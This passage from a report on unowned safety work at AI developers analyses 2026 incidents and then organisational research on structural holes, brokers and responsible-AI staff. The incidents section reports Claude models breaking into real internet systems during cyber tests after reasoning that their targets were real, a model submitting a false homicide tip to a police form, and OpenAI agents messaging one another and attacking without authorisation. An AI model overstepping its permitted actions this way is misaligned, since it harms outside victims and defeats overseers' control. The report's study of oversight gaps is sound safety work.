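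At first the earliest known incident dated from April. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed this incident because it overlooked a set of test records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. Some of the test machines had therefore been online for about half a year before either company realised. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, covering much more than cybersecurity tests, and found nothing else as serious.

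Two separate tasks went undone here, and they had different problems.

One task was to check that the machines were offline before a test began. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have done this, and Anthropic accepts that measures on both sides might have prevented the break-ins. The best explanation is that each company relied on the other. Anthropic told its model that there was no internet access, so it presumably thought Irregular's set-up was offline. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted the connection or would block it. But Anthropic hasn't explained what the misunderstanding was about, and Irregular was still investigating in July. If the contract clearly assigned the check to Irregular, the failure was Irregular's mistake, but if the contract never mentioned the check, nobody was responsible for it.

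Even if each company was relying on the other, this wasn't quite diffusion of responsibility, because neither knew that the machines were online.

The other task was to read the records of what the models had done, which Anthropic already had. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In all four runs of one exercise, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, and anyone who read that line would have seen the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample afterwards. Someone was therefore responsible for the sampling, but apparently nobody was responsible for reading the rest, so the evidence stayed in a test record, like the six logs in the hospital case. Once Anthropic assigned people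 to look, they found three incidents in about a day.

### Why Anthropic's security work missed Irregular's machines

Anthropic was working to strengthen its defences at the time. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over research and other work where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, brought in researchers by rotation, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer. As a result, Anthropic's own computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default. A similar block on Irregular's machines would have kept Claude off the internet. Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

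The aims of the effort largely explain this. The security team was worried that attackers would target its models, and that its growing use of AI agents would expose its own systems. Irregular's test environments were harmless by those measures. They ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, and everything inside them was fictional. The danger was that the test machines could harm strangers on the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that such an environment can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

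The method probably contributed as well. If each team has to secure its own part before it can return to normal work, a machine that belongs to another company is unlikely to be on any team's list. This resembles what Heath and Staudenmayer call component focus. Anthropic had also largely relied on a single layer of defence for these tests, the configuration of the environment, so nothing else stopped the model when that configuration was wrong.

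The April effort closed gaps that might have harmed Anthropic itself, but the remaining gap harmed other people. This pattern fits the rival explanation, that companies tolerate gaps that harm outsiders. But no evidence has come out that anyone at Anthropic had noticed the open connection and put off dealing with it. The company also stopped the tests the same day it found signs of the connection, when people who had been tolerating the gap would have had reasons to delay.

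That reaction is weaker evidence than it might seem, though, because it came two days after a competitor's disclosure made this kind of failure front-page news. By then, ignoring such a failure would have been very damaging. Members of Congress drew attention to the timing in a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, and complained that Anthropic was unwilling to provide information they had asked for. The most useful evidence would show whether anyone asked about Irregular's network before July, and what answer they got.

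### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The third case did far less damage, but its dates are unusually clear. On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The page gave no description, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, and it submitted the form.

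Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Somebody had therefore thought about what the model might do to real websites and written rules against it, but the rules were incomplete. The task had an owner who did it imperfectly. None of the four situations described earlier covers that, and it would be a stretch to call the task unowned.

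The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). It published its report two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, a total of 81 days.

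Those two periods need different explanations. The most likely explanation for the first is again that nobody had the task of reading these logs for harm to outsiders. The police could hardly have caught the tip, since to them it was one more piece of spam, so only Anthropic was in a position to notice. Anthropic's search of 481 million records, reported on 9 September, covered many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It isn't public whether the Philadelphia run was among them. Even if it was, the people searching were looking for serious break-ins and could easily have overlooked a web form.

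During the last nine days, at least one person knew and could presumably have had someone call the police. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic had contacted the victims within three days of identifying what had happened. This time it had more cases to sort out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several other unintended actions, some of them on websites of federal, state and local agencies, and the company says it notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic hasn't explained the delay. Sorting out these cases may have taken the nine days, or someone may have chosen to hold back the calls until the report was nearly ready, in which case an owner knew and decided to wait.

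The company described the impact of all these cases as minimal, which is reasonable from its point of view for one form in a spam folder. But the police statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) pointed to the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" behind unsolved cases. A task of this kind easily ends up without an owner when the people who would assign it think the possible harm is small and the people who might be harmed don't know the test exists.

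### Misjudged severity, haste and new behaviour

Misjudged severity explains OpenAI's response to the June alert better than a missing owner does. ExploitGym is designed to make models attack things, so an alarm traced to an ExploitGym run can look like a false alarm. How reasonable the on-call staff's advice was depends on how many similar alarms they had already traced to harmless tests, which OpenAI does not report. If there had been dozens, most people would have given the same advice. The warnings are also much easier to notice now that everyone knows what happened next.

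Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers were responsible for these warnings but misjudged them. People can underrate an incident even when they study it carefully. In July, Anthropic thought that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, after more thorough analysis, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

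The evidence for haste is thinner. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests about a day after bringing the rebuilt Artifactory online, which seems quick for a service that an intruder had controlled, but nobody has published whether a deadline lay behind the restart. Anthropic has disclosed more about its training. By spring 2026, it was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them, and in April it froze changes for about a month to catch up. The staff didn't have enough time to do the checking they were assigned, which is an ownership failure in the sense used here. But lack of time doesn't explain the problem with Irregular's machines, because checking a network connection takes little time and the problem went back to January.

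OpenAI puts some weight on the incident's novelty, calling it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation and saying that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is convincing for the messages between agents, because a security engineer who found them would have had no rule for interpreting them, and a safety researcher might never have seen them. It is much less convincing for the internet access, because a closed machine reaching the internet is a familiar kind of security breach, and the team in May evidently knew that the access was forbidden. At Anthropic, the underlying fault was a connection left open by mistake, which is a very ordinary security failure.

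Novelty and the lack of an owner can both explain a missed warning. Companies assign tasks based on what they have seen before, so often nobody is responsible for a new kind of behaviour when it first appears. But novelty can't excuse the fact that nobody was responsible for this behaviour six weeks later, after two groups of people at OpenAI had seen it.

More documents may become public. The Next Web reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. European rules may help less, because the requirement to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never released. The most useful documents would be the messages of 27 June, which should show who received the on-call staff's advice, and any approval for the tests to resume on 7 July.

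## Structural holes: missing links between teams

In May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages on a message board, and in July the leaders of the company's incident response still didn't know about it. A sociologist might look for a **structural hole** here, a missing link between two groups that could use each other's information.

In *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, the sociologist Ronald Burt explains that people on either side of a hole may know about each other, but they focus on their own work and pay little attention to the other group's. He compares the hole to an insulator in an electric circuit. Two contacts on opposite sides of it are more useful as sources than two from the same team, who would mostly repeat each other.

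Structural holes can form even when no one is keeping secrets. People who work together get tired of explaining themselves and develop a shorthand that outsiders can't follow, as Burt, Kilduff and Tasselli (2013) point out in *Social Network Analysis*.

### What a broker gains

A **broker** is someone who connects people who aren't otherwise in touch. According to Burt, brokers hear about a wider range of things, and sooner, than colleagues whose contacts are all on one team. In the invented hospital case, the alignment researcher found out about the six logs only because he followed another team's channel.

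Brokers also have some control over what others learn. If the hospital and the developer's safety staff communicate only through one product manager, she decides what each side hears, when, and in what words. She can describe the hospital's four false claims as a safety problem or as four more bugs. Burt argues that this gives brokers a disproportionate say in whose interests prevail. Some brokers use that influence to bring the two sides together, while others profit from keeping them apart. The organisation or the public may not share in the broker's advantage. Burt's examples of nimble brokers include drug traffickers and people who commit health insurance fraud.

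### Measuring constraint

Burt measures a person's lack of access to holes with an index called **network constraint**. It is high when someone's contacts spend much of their time with each other, so that they all lead back to the same circle. For a person *i*, the formula is:

*C* = Σ<sub>j</sub> ( *p*<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>q</sub> *p*<sub>iq</sub> × *p*<sub>qj</sub> )²

Here *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of *i*'s networking time that goes directly to contact *j*. The product *p*<sub>iq</sub> × *p*<sub>qj</sub> is *i*'s indirect share through another contact, *q*, who spends some of their own time with *j*. For each contact *j*, we add the direct share to the indirect shares through all the other contacts and square the total. The constraint is the sum of these squares.

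Suppose a safety lead divides her time equally among three people, one each from evaluations, safeguards and product. If they don't know one another, there are no indirect shares. Each contact adds (1/3)² = 1/9, so her constraint is 3/9, or about 0.33.

If all three know one another and every tie is equally strong, each of them also divides their time three ways, between the lead and the other two. The evaluator's direct share of the lead's time is still 1/3, but there are also two indirect shares of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, one through safeguards and one through product. The total is 5/9, and its square is 25/81. Adding the squares for all three contacts gives 75/81, or about 0.93. If only the evaluator and the product manager know each other, the result is 0.61.

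A person with a single contact scores 1, so at 0.93 the lead probably learns little more from three people than she would from one. At 0.33 she has three separate sources. This helps her more than it helps her employer, because the three teams may depend on her for news of one another and could lose touch when she changes jobs.

Constraint also falls as the number of contacts grows, even if they all belong to the same circle. Ten contacts who all know one another give a score of 0.36, almost the same as three contacts who don't know one another. A low score therefore doesn't prove that somebody spans a structural hole.

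### Burt's study of 673 managers

Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. In an online survey, he asked them to suggest one change that would improve the supply chain. He also asked whom they had discussed the idea with, whom they usually talked to about supply-chain issues, and how often those people talked to each other. He received 455 responses. He got data on the managers' pay, evaluations and promotions from company records.

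The company had many structural holes between its business units. Burt counted 514 connections among 89 senior people at the core of the network, and only 15 of them directly linked managers in different business units. The rest were within a unit or involved headquarters.

Managers with low constraint did better on most measures. In Burt's model, a manager with a constraint of 10, out of a maximum of 100, has a 68 per cent chance of a promotion or an above-average raise within the year, compared with 28 per cent for a manager at 100. A manager at 10 also has a 32 per cent chance of being rated outstanding two years in a row, double the company average. Pay was related to constraint mainly in the senior ranks, and Burt found no relationship in the two lowest. Directors and vice presidents earned about $690 more for each point their constraint was below that of their peers, after Burt allowed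 for differences such as age, education and location.

Two senior managers rated the 455 ideas from 1 to 5 without seeing who had suggested them. Ideas from the least constrained third of managers scored 2.4 on average, and both judges dismissed 14 per cent of them. For the most constrained third, the average was 1.5 and both judges dismissed 43 per cent. One judge said he hadn't rated ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

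The ratings show only what two executives valued. Both ran large business units, so they may have favoured ideas about working across units, which brokers are well placed to have. Burt replies that judges who favoured concerns like their own should have rated higher-ranking managers' ideas more highly. They did, but the difference disappeared once he controlled for constraint. This reply is reasonable, though he concedes that only an experiment could settle the matter.

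The most constrained managers were also much less likely to answer the survey. Burt suggests they had learned to keep quiet because senior managers dismissed their ideas. The method may also explain part of this result. Burt counted everyone a manager named and everyone who named that manager, so managers who skipped the survey had fewer recorded contacts, which tended to raise their constraint scores.

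### From seeing a gap to closing it

Few of the ideas seem to have gone far. Of the managers who suggested one, 31 per cent had never discussed it with anyone at the company. The rest had mostly discussed it with colleagues in their own close circle. Ten months after the survey, Burt showed a list of 100 top ideas to the person who now ran the company's supply-chain operations and asked whether the managers behind them had tried to win support. As far as this person knew, 16 had. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but trying to win support for an idea does not mean it was carried out.

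In an earlier draft, *Social Origins of Good Ideas* (2003), Burt wrote that "having a good idea is distinct from doing something with it". The company rewarded its brokers with raises and promotions, but the structural holes remained, even though the managers had been there for 18 years on average and had plenty of time to close them.

Burt thinks managers discussed their ideas mainly to show competence and entertain familiar colleagues. Some bosses also discouraged anything more ambitious. One told Burt that he didn't want his staff even thinking about alternatives, because "all I want is to be good enough and on schedule". A manager at an AI developer might well feel the same ten days before a release.

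The study gives no sign that managers who proposed an improvement became responsible for carrying it out. The 16 who tried to carry out their ideas tended to have more contacts in other groups and to have discussed the ideas beyond their closest colleagues, so brokerage may help with action as well as with ideas. Even so, a developer that hires well-connected people will probably hear more warnings like the six logs but might not act on many more of them. Safety warnings might be acted on more often than supply-chain ideas because they are more urgent, or less often because acting on them can delay a release.

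### Holes in communication and unowned tasks

A structural hole is a lack of communication between teams, and an unowned task is one that no team is responsible for. Either can occur without the other, as these invented cases show.

| | The task has an owner | The task has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| **The teams talk regularly** | Safeguards and product meet every morning. A safeguards engineer has the job of closing accounts that misuse a new app. | Safeguards and product meet every morning and often complain that a partner's app still uses a withdrawn model. Neither team has the job of getting it removed. |
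| **There is a hole between the teams** | A security engineer cuts test machines off from the internet before each run, using a checklist. She has never spoken to the evaluators who use them. | The policy team has promised a regulator that the company will keep its test logs for a year. The storage engineers delete them after 90 days. Nobody has the job of comparing the two. |

For the withdrawn model, someone has to give one of the teams the job and the authority to make the partner act. More meetings wouldn't help, because the teams already meet every day. For the deleted logs, the teams need both a connection, so that someone discovers that the promise and the deletion schedule conflict, and an owner who is responsible for keeping the logs from then on.

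The security engineer's task gets done despite the hole, as long as nothing changes. But if the evaluators start using another company's machines, they may not think to tell her, and her checklist won't include them. She will still be responsible for the task as she understands it, which leaves nobody responsible for checking the new machines.

Structural holes probably make unowned tasks more likely, because a manager can't assign a task that nobody has noticed. Many holes are harmless, though, because the teams need little from each other. The unattended interfaces at Pratt & Whitney were more worrying because one team's component depended on another's.

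### Able people or useful positions

Brokers may do well because they are capable people who make contacts everywhere and would have good ideas in any position. Personality does seem to affect who becomes a broker. Oh and Kilduff (2008), in *The Ripple Effect of Personality on Social Structure*, studied 162 Korean entrepreneurs in a Canadian city and found that those who readily adapted their behaviour to different groups tended to be brokers within the Korean community. Burt and colleagues describe a study of a Dutch hospital in which people with this trait were also more likely to move into new bridging positions over time, which is hard to explain if the trait only develops once someone is in such a position.

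But ability doesn't seem to explain everything. Among the 114 electronics managers who had grades from a company leadership programme, brokers had earned better grades, but the grades didn't predict how the judges rated a manager's idea once Burt allowed for the manager's network. Burt also measured the networks of investment officers at a financial firm five months before the firm set their bonuses. Officers with less constrained networks received larger bonuses than expected for their rank and seniority. Because he measured the networks first, it is less likely that the bonuses produced them, although talent could still explain both.

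An experiment can control for talent more directly by assigning people to network positions at random. Burt, Reagans and Volvovsky (2021) did this with small laboratory teams in *Network brokerage and the perception of leadership* and found that access to structural holes can cause others to see someone as a leader. However, the participants also reshaped the networks they were given, and being seen as a leader doesn't show that someone can get a safety test repeated.

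Burt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 review that many brokers perform no better than people in the most closed networks. The rewards of brokerage also depend on the broker's social standing, according to *Structural Holes Capstone, Cautions, and Enthusiasms* (2021). A junior evaluator with friends in every team may see a problem early but be unable to get anyone senior to listen. A developer that wants brokers to raise safety concerns should therefore consider their standing as well as their contacts.

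### Dense ties and follow-through

The sociologist James Coleman argued that people benefit most from closed networks, in which everyone is connected. As Burt summarises the argument, members can't escape each other's notice and can act together against anyone who breaks a promise, so it is safer for them to trust each other. One of Coleman's examples is a savings club whose members all pay in regularly and take turns collecting the money. The club works only if those who collect early keep paying.

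Following up a safety warning depends on similar promises. If the evaluators, the product manager and the hospital's staff all know one another, several people will notice if the product manager doesn't make the call she promised. If only one broker connects them, the broker can forget to pass on a message without anyone finding out.

Coleman's best-known evidence is that high school students were less likely to drop out where the adults around them probably knew one another, such as in religious schools and in neighbourhoods where the family had lived for years. Burt objects that staying in school is a low standard, and that different factors may determine who excels. He cites a study of 9,241 students in which those whose parents knew their friends' parents made smaller gains in mathematics.

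This objection is stronger for managers' bonuses than for safety work. Many safety tasks are more like staying in school, because it matters that nobody skips them but doing them brilliantly adds little. So although Coleman's evidence comes from teenagers, it may be more relevant to whether safety work gets done than Burt's results on pay, promotion and ideas.

Burt tries to reconcile the two views. He argues that varied contacts outside a group bring in new information, while dense ties or a clear leader inside it help the group act on that information, so a group with both should perform best. Part of his evidence is a study by Ray Reagans and Ezra Zuckerman of 223 corporate research units. Units produced more when their scientists communicated closely with one another and had joined the company at different times, which suggests varied outside contacts. Burt says the overall picture is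 his own inference, and he uses "performance" loosely to cover innovation, evaluations, promotion, pay and profit.

A study of sports teams, *Learning from Others, Together* (2014), gives this combination only qualified support. Having dense ties within a team was associated with worse performance unless the team ranked in roughly the top quarter for brokerage. Outside links improved performance only when teammates shared them. If safety teams work the same way, the alignment researcher who happens to read another team's channel is a weak safeguard. It would be better for several members of the evaluations team to know the people who deal with the hospital.

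None of these studies was done at an AI developer, and it isn't clear whether any developer has published network data on its staff. Collecting the data needn't be difficult, since Burt used a short online survey. But a developer that reorganises its teams every few months would have to repeat the survey often, and staff might answer less frankly if they thought managers would judge them by their answers.

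## Who takes on unowned safety work in AI companies

Burt studied who was in a position to carry news between groups. Other researchers start from people's jobs and call someone whose work regularly crosses between teams or organisations a **boundary spanner**. The alignment researcher in the hospital case was one, though nobody had given him that role. He may be fairly typical. In interviews about AI ethics at technology companies, many of the people who followed up problems between teams did so on top of their official jobs, and few could decide what happened next.

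### Jobs on the boundary

In *Boundary Spanning Roles and Organization Structure* (1977), Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker gave boundary spanners two functions. They process information, by selecting what their colleagues need to know from outside the organisation, and they represent the organisation to outsiders. A policy specialist at an AI developer does both when she tells the evaluators what worries a regulator and tells the regulator what the evaluators have found. Her colleagues depend on her judgement, because if she mistakes an important question from a regulator for a routine one, the evaluators may never hear it.

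Michael Tushman's *Special Boundary Roles in the Innovation Process* (1977) applied the idea to research and development. Laboratory groups develop their own terms and assumptions, so they need someone who keeps up with an outside field, understands it and explains it to colleagues in their own language. Researchers call this person a gatekeeper.

Gatekeepers don't help every group. Tushman and Ralph Katz's *External Communication and Project Performance* (1980) compared project groups with and without them in a single research and development organisation. It reported that gatekeepers linked a group to the outside only if its work was local, meaning that it depended on the organisation's own methods and terms. Groups with more universal tasks did better when their members talked to outsiders directly. AI developers have both sorts of work. An alignment researcher can read another company's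 paper unaided, but may need someone from the product team to explain how that team sorts customer complaints.

### Five types of broker

A broker passes something from a source to a recipient. In 1989, the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez classified brokers by the groups that they and their contacts belong to. If each person belongs to one group, there are five ways to distribute the three people among groups. The table uses the definitions in *Brokerage*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, and treats each team at a developer as a group. The examples are invented.

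| Type | Who belongs to which group | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three share a group | An evaluations lead passes one tester's odd result to another tester |
| Gatekeeper | The broker and the recipient share a group, and the source is outside it | A post-training manager gets requests from other teams and chooses which ones her engineers see |
| Representative | The source and the broker share a group, and the recipient is outside it | An evaluator presents her team's results to the product team |
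| Consultant, or itinerant broker | The source and the recipient share a group, and the broker is outside it | A security engineer tells one product manager what another has promised a customer |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | The alignment researcher takes the evaluators' six logs to a product manager |

A broker's type depends on how we group people. If each company is a group, the alignment researcher becomes a coordinator, because he, the evaluator and the product manager all work for the same developer. The product manager is then the developer's representative when she calls the hospital and the developer's gatekeeper when she brings back the four cases.

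The types are useful for guessing where a message might get lost. A representative who reports her own team's mistake may embarrass people she works with every day, so she has a reason to soften the report. A liaison has less reason to soften it but may have little standing with either side. However, the types describe only how information travels, so all five brokers in the table could do their part perfectly and still leave nobody responsible for repeating the dose test.

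### Appointed spanners and actual ones

A company that notices a gap between two teams will often appoint someone to bridge it. In *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice* (2005), Levina and Vaast distinguish these nominated boundary spanners from "boundary spanners-in-practice", the people who do the work. In two field studies that followed organisations over time, they found that nominated spanners don't always become spanners in practice. They also allow for people who do the work without being nominated.

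According to Levina and Vaast, a boundary spanner has to build a joint activity in which both groups have a stake, and each group has to change its habits a little to make room for it. This requires both groups to accept the spanner as at least a marginal participant in their work. The spanner also needs resources, which Levina and Vaast sort into four kinds, following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu: money and time, expertise, contacts, and the recognised power to say what counts as important.

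Appointing someone mainly provides the last of these. Suppose the developer in the hospital case appoints a safety liaison between the evaluations and product teams. Her title gets her into both teams' meetings, but if she can't read a test log, the evaluators have little reason to bring her an odd result. The alignment researcher, by contrast, understood the logs, and the evaluators didn't mind him in their channel, but he had no title that obliged the product team to listen.

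People appointed to link teams may also avoid the role. Earlier studies reviewed by Levina and Vaast found that its conflicting demands lead to stress and burnout. Some well-qualified people stay within one group because they don't want to be marginal in both. Others keep the role but fail at it. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators found that a manager in charge of the flight had ignored important requests from engineers because the requests hadn't come through proper channels.

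An organisation chart shows only who has been assigned the work. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether OpenAI's head of preparedness had much standing with the teams the job was meant to connect, or whether about five months was long enough to gain any.

### Who did the work before 2025

In the late 2010s, after several scandals, large technology companies began hiring people to work on **responsible AI**, the industry's usual name for efforts to keep AI products from being unfair, intrusive or otherwise harmful. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on 17 interviews with people doing this work at companies with more than 1,000 staff and a large presence in California. Their titles ranged from responsible AI lead and civil liberties lead to head of a policy, product or legal team, according to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020).

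Metcalf and colleagues call the people who take on this work "ethics owners". In the companies they studied, "owning" a project means being responsible for it, often across several divisions, and making sure each division does its part. Ownership as this report uses the term also requires the authority and time to do the work, which an ethics owner could lack. The interviewees struggled to say where in the company their work belonged, since legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design all seemed close to it. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the companies were fitting ethics into the gaps between existing functions.

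Ethics owners also knew about only part of the harm they were supposed to prevent. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) reports that ethics owners had information about their company's users but very little about anyone else its products affected. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic harmed people who were not its users. Neither the Philadelphia police nor the organisations whose systems Claude broke into had agreed to take part in a test, and an ethics owner who followed customer feedback would have learned nothing about them.

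Many of the people doing responsible-AI work had no official role in it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that when someone raised a new issue, people tended to ask "Whose job is this?" Another took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

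In several cases, a company gave unowned work to a new full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. But Rakova and colleagues looked for people already doing this kind of work, and found some of them through other interviewees, so their sample can't show how many problems nobody took up.

### Measuring without deciding

The people who did take up a problem could usually investigate it but not settle it. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), four of whom worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. The ethics staff said most colleagues were friendly and agreed with them in principle, but trouble arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set deadlines partly to beat investors' expectations.

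The ethics staff had no authority, so they relied on persuasion. One looked for the most influential person on each product team before presenting any results. Another described having to "ping" engineers for help, but not too often. Some product teams treated the problem as somebody else's and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to fix it.

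A team that sees no need for help may never ask for it. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never consulted the company's fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface". But academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines how technology companies go from finding a problem to changing a product. It draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies. The interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. They could describe their tests in detail but often didn't know how product teams had made their decisions. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's work, but fixing it can take time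 or require dropping features.

A company can have formal rules and still leave its ethics staff in this position. One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Yet many interviewees thought that product managers should have the last word, because they also had to consider costs and benefits to users. This view is reasonable when product managers receive the evidence and can weigh it fairly, but harder to defend when their own targets depend on launching.

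Ethics staff found some ways to work around their lack of authority. Ahlawat and colleagues report that Deng and colleagues (2023) identified two tactics in fairness work that spans different functions. In "bridging", ethics staff use training and documents to explain ideas such as fairness to product teams. In "piggybacking", they attach their work to an existing company procedure, for instance by adding a checklist to the privacy review.

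The second tactic is closer to giving the task an owner. Someone already runs the privacy review, has time for it and expects product teams to attend. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and the privacy reviewer may not understand the answers. If the developer in the hospital case had added a question about false claims to such a review, a product manager could have ticked the box in good faith because of the passing score.

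### Reorganisations and personal risk

Because the work depended on personal relationships, a change of staff could undo it. One intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months, and said nobody knew which projects earlier teams had tried. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of companies where nobody fully understood how a particular model worked because its developers had left. In one case, after a company laid off a senior member of its ethics staff, it informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work, without the time and probably without the authority that the senior employee had.

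Ali and colleagues argue that these arrangements shift the risk of reform from the company to individuals. A company that wants ethical products but gives nobody the authority to delay them leaves each employee to decide whether to make a fuss. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He said people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions.

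Interviewees from marginalised groups described more of this pressure. Some felt obliged to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and met hostility when they did. The study relies on a small number of personal accounts, so it can't show how often people suffered for speaking up. It may also have missed some of the worst cases, because the researchers approached more than 150 people and many declined to take part, some citing non-disclosure agreements.

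### What had changed by 2025

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who described themselves as advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at one large technology company, which also employed two of the researchers. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six more volunteered for formal work such as training and advising product teams, and the other eight raised issues as they came up in their ordinary jobs.

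The studies show that the work still depended heavily on unpaid effort years after companies had published principles and set up teams. The share of interviewees who volunteered rose from 11 of 26 in 2019 to 14 of 22 in the later study, but this doesn't show that volunteering became more common. The studies used different methods to select interviewees, and Duran and colleagues deliberately included people without an official role.

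Complaints about rewards had hardly changed either. In 2019, volunteers hadn't known how to fit this work into their performance reviews. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that leaders said they loved responsible AI but didn't include it in the company's formal objectives or recognise people for doing it. Another described preparing plans and asking for resources, only to be "shut down over and over again".

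Formal reviews became more useful, at least at some companies. Rakova and colleagues found a few such reviews in 2019, but most organisations acted only under outside pressure. By 2023, the more established ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied had made reviews a normal part of releasing a product, with named people approving each stage. Some of these reviews had begun as optional, and ethics staff went from team to team asking people to take part. One of the advocates in the 2025 study said a review committee could stop a product that didn't meet a minimum standard.

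Yet the advocates often preferred not to use such rules. One compared a policy to a hammer and recommended tapping gently at first. Another avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about good design, just as an interviewee in the 2023 study had avoided "fairness" and "ethics". Presenting safety work as ordinary product improvement may well be the quickest way to get something fixed, but it gives managers less reason to credit the advocates or to notice that the company needs someone to do this work permanently.

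Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams acted mainly on issues they could see as a matter of regulation or product quality, and rarely on others. The false dose checks would probably qualify as a quality problem, because the hospital is a customer. It would be harder to persuade a product manager to act on a test that sends made-up tips to a police website, because no customer notices any difference in the product.

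Advocates had also learned to turn a worry into something that others could act on. One said that sympathetic managers needed a page, a slide deck or a recording, because they couldn't pass a message on without "something to hold on to". Another showed executives a table of 50 shortcomings, all marked red, and explained how many people and how much time improving would take. The researcher in the hospital case did much the same when he wrote two pages for the review committee, skilled work that his company had not assigned to anyone.

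### The positions compared

Responsible-AI staff and volunteers appear throughout these studies. Evaluation leads also matter for unowned safety tasks because they see test results early, and policy staff matter because they hear from outsiders. The table compares these four groups with product managers, who hold much of the authority that the others lack.

| Position | What they see | What they can decide | What they are rewarded for |
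|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI staff | Problems in several products, if the product teams let them in | How to measure a problem and, where reviews are compulsory, sometimes whether a product may launch | Tools and advice that product teams use. The harm they prevent is hard to show |
| Evaluation leads | Test results and logs, often before anyone else | Which tests to run and what to report | Reliable results on schedule, and sometimes new methods |
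| Policy staff | Regulators' questions, public criticism and the company's promises | Often what to tell outsiders, but seldom what engineers do | Good relations with governments and no embarrassing surprises |
| Volunteers | Problems close to their own work, and whatever colleagues mention | Only what their ordinary jobs allow | Their ordinary jobs |
| Product managers | Schedules, budgets and customers' complaints | Features, spending and much of the timing | Launches, revenue and use of the product |

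The entries for evaluation leads and policy staff are partly inferred. Only four of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked in policy, and Ahlawat and colleagues didn't seek out policy or legal teams. Several people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ran fairness tests, which is different from leading the evaluations of a frontier model.

In this comparison, the people most likely to notice a problem early have the least power to stop a product. Giving the alignment researcher a seat on the release committee would only partly fix this, because he would still have his own research to finish. If the task went to a product manager, she would have the authority and budget to do it, but her bonus might depend on the release she would have to delay.

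Product managers can also help with this work. People in product or project management were the largest group of interviewees in three of the studies: six of 26 for Rakova and colleagues, ten of 26 for Ahlawat and colleagues, and ten of 22 for Duran and colleagues. They may just have been easier to recruit. But a product manager's job is to get different specialists to finish something together, which is good preparation for following up a warning that involves four teams. A developer that needs someone to own such a task might do well to choose a product manager who isn't also responsible for the launch date.

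### Tasks that don't lead to promotion

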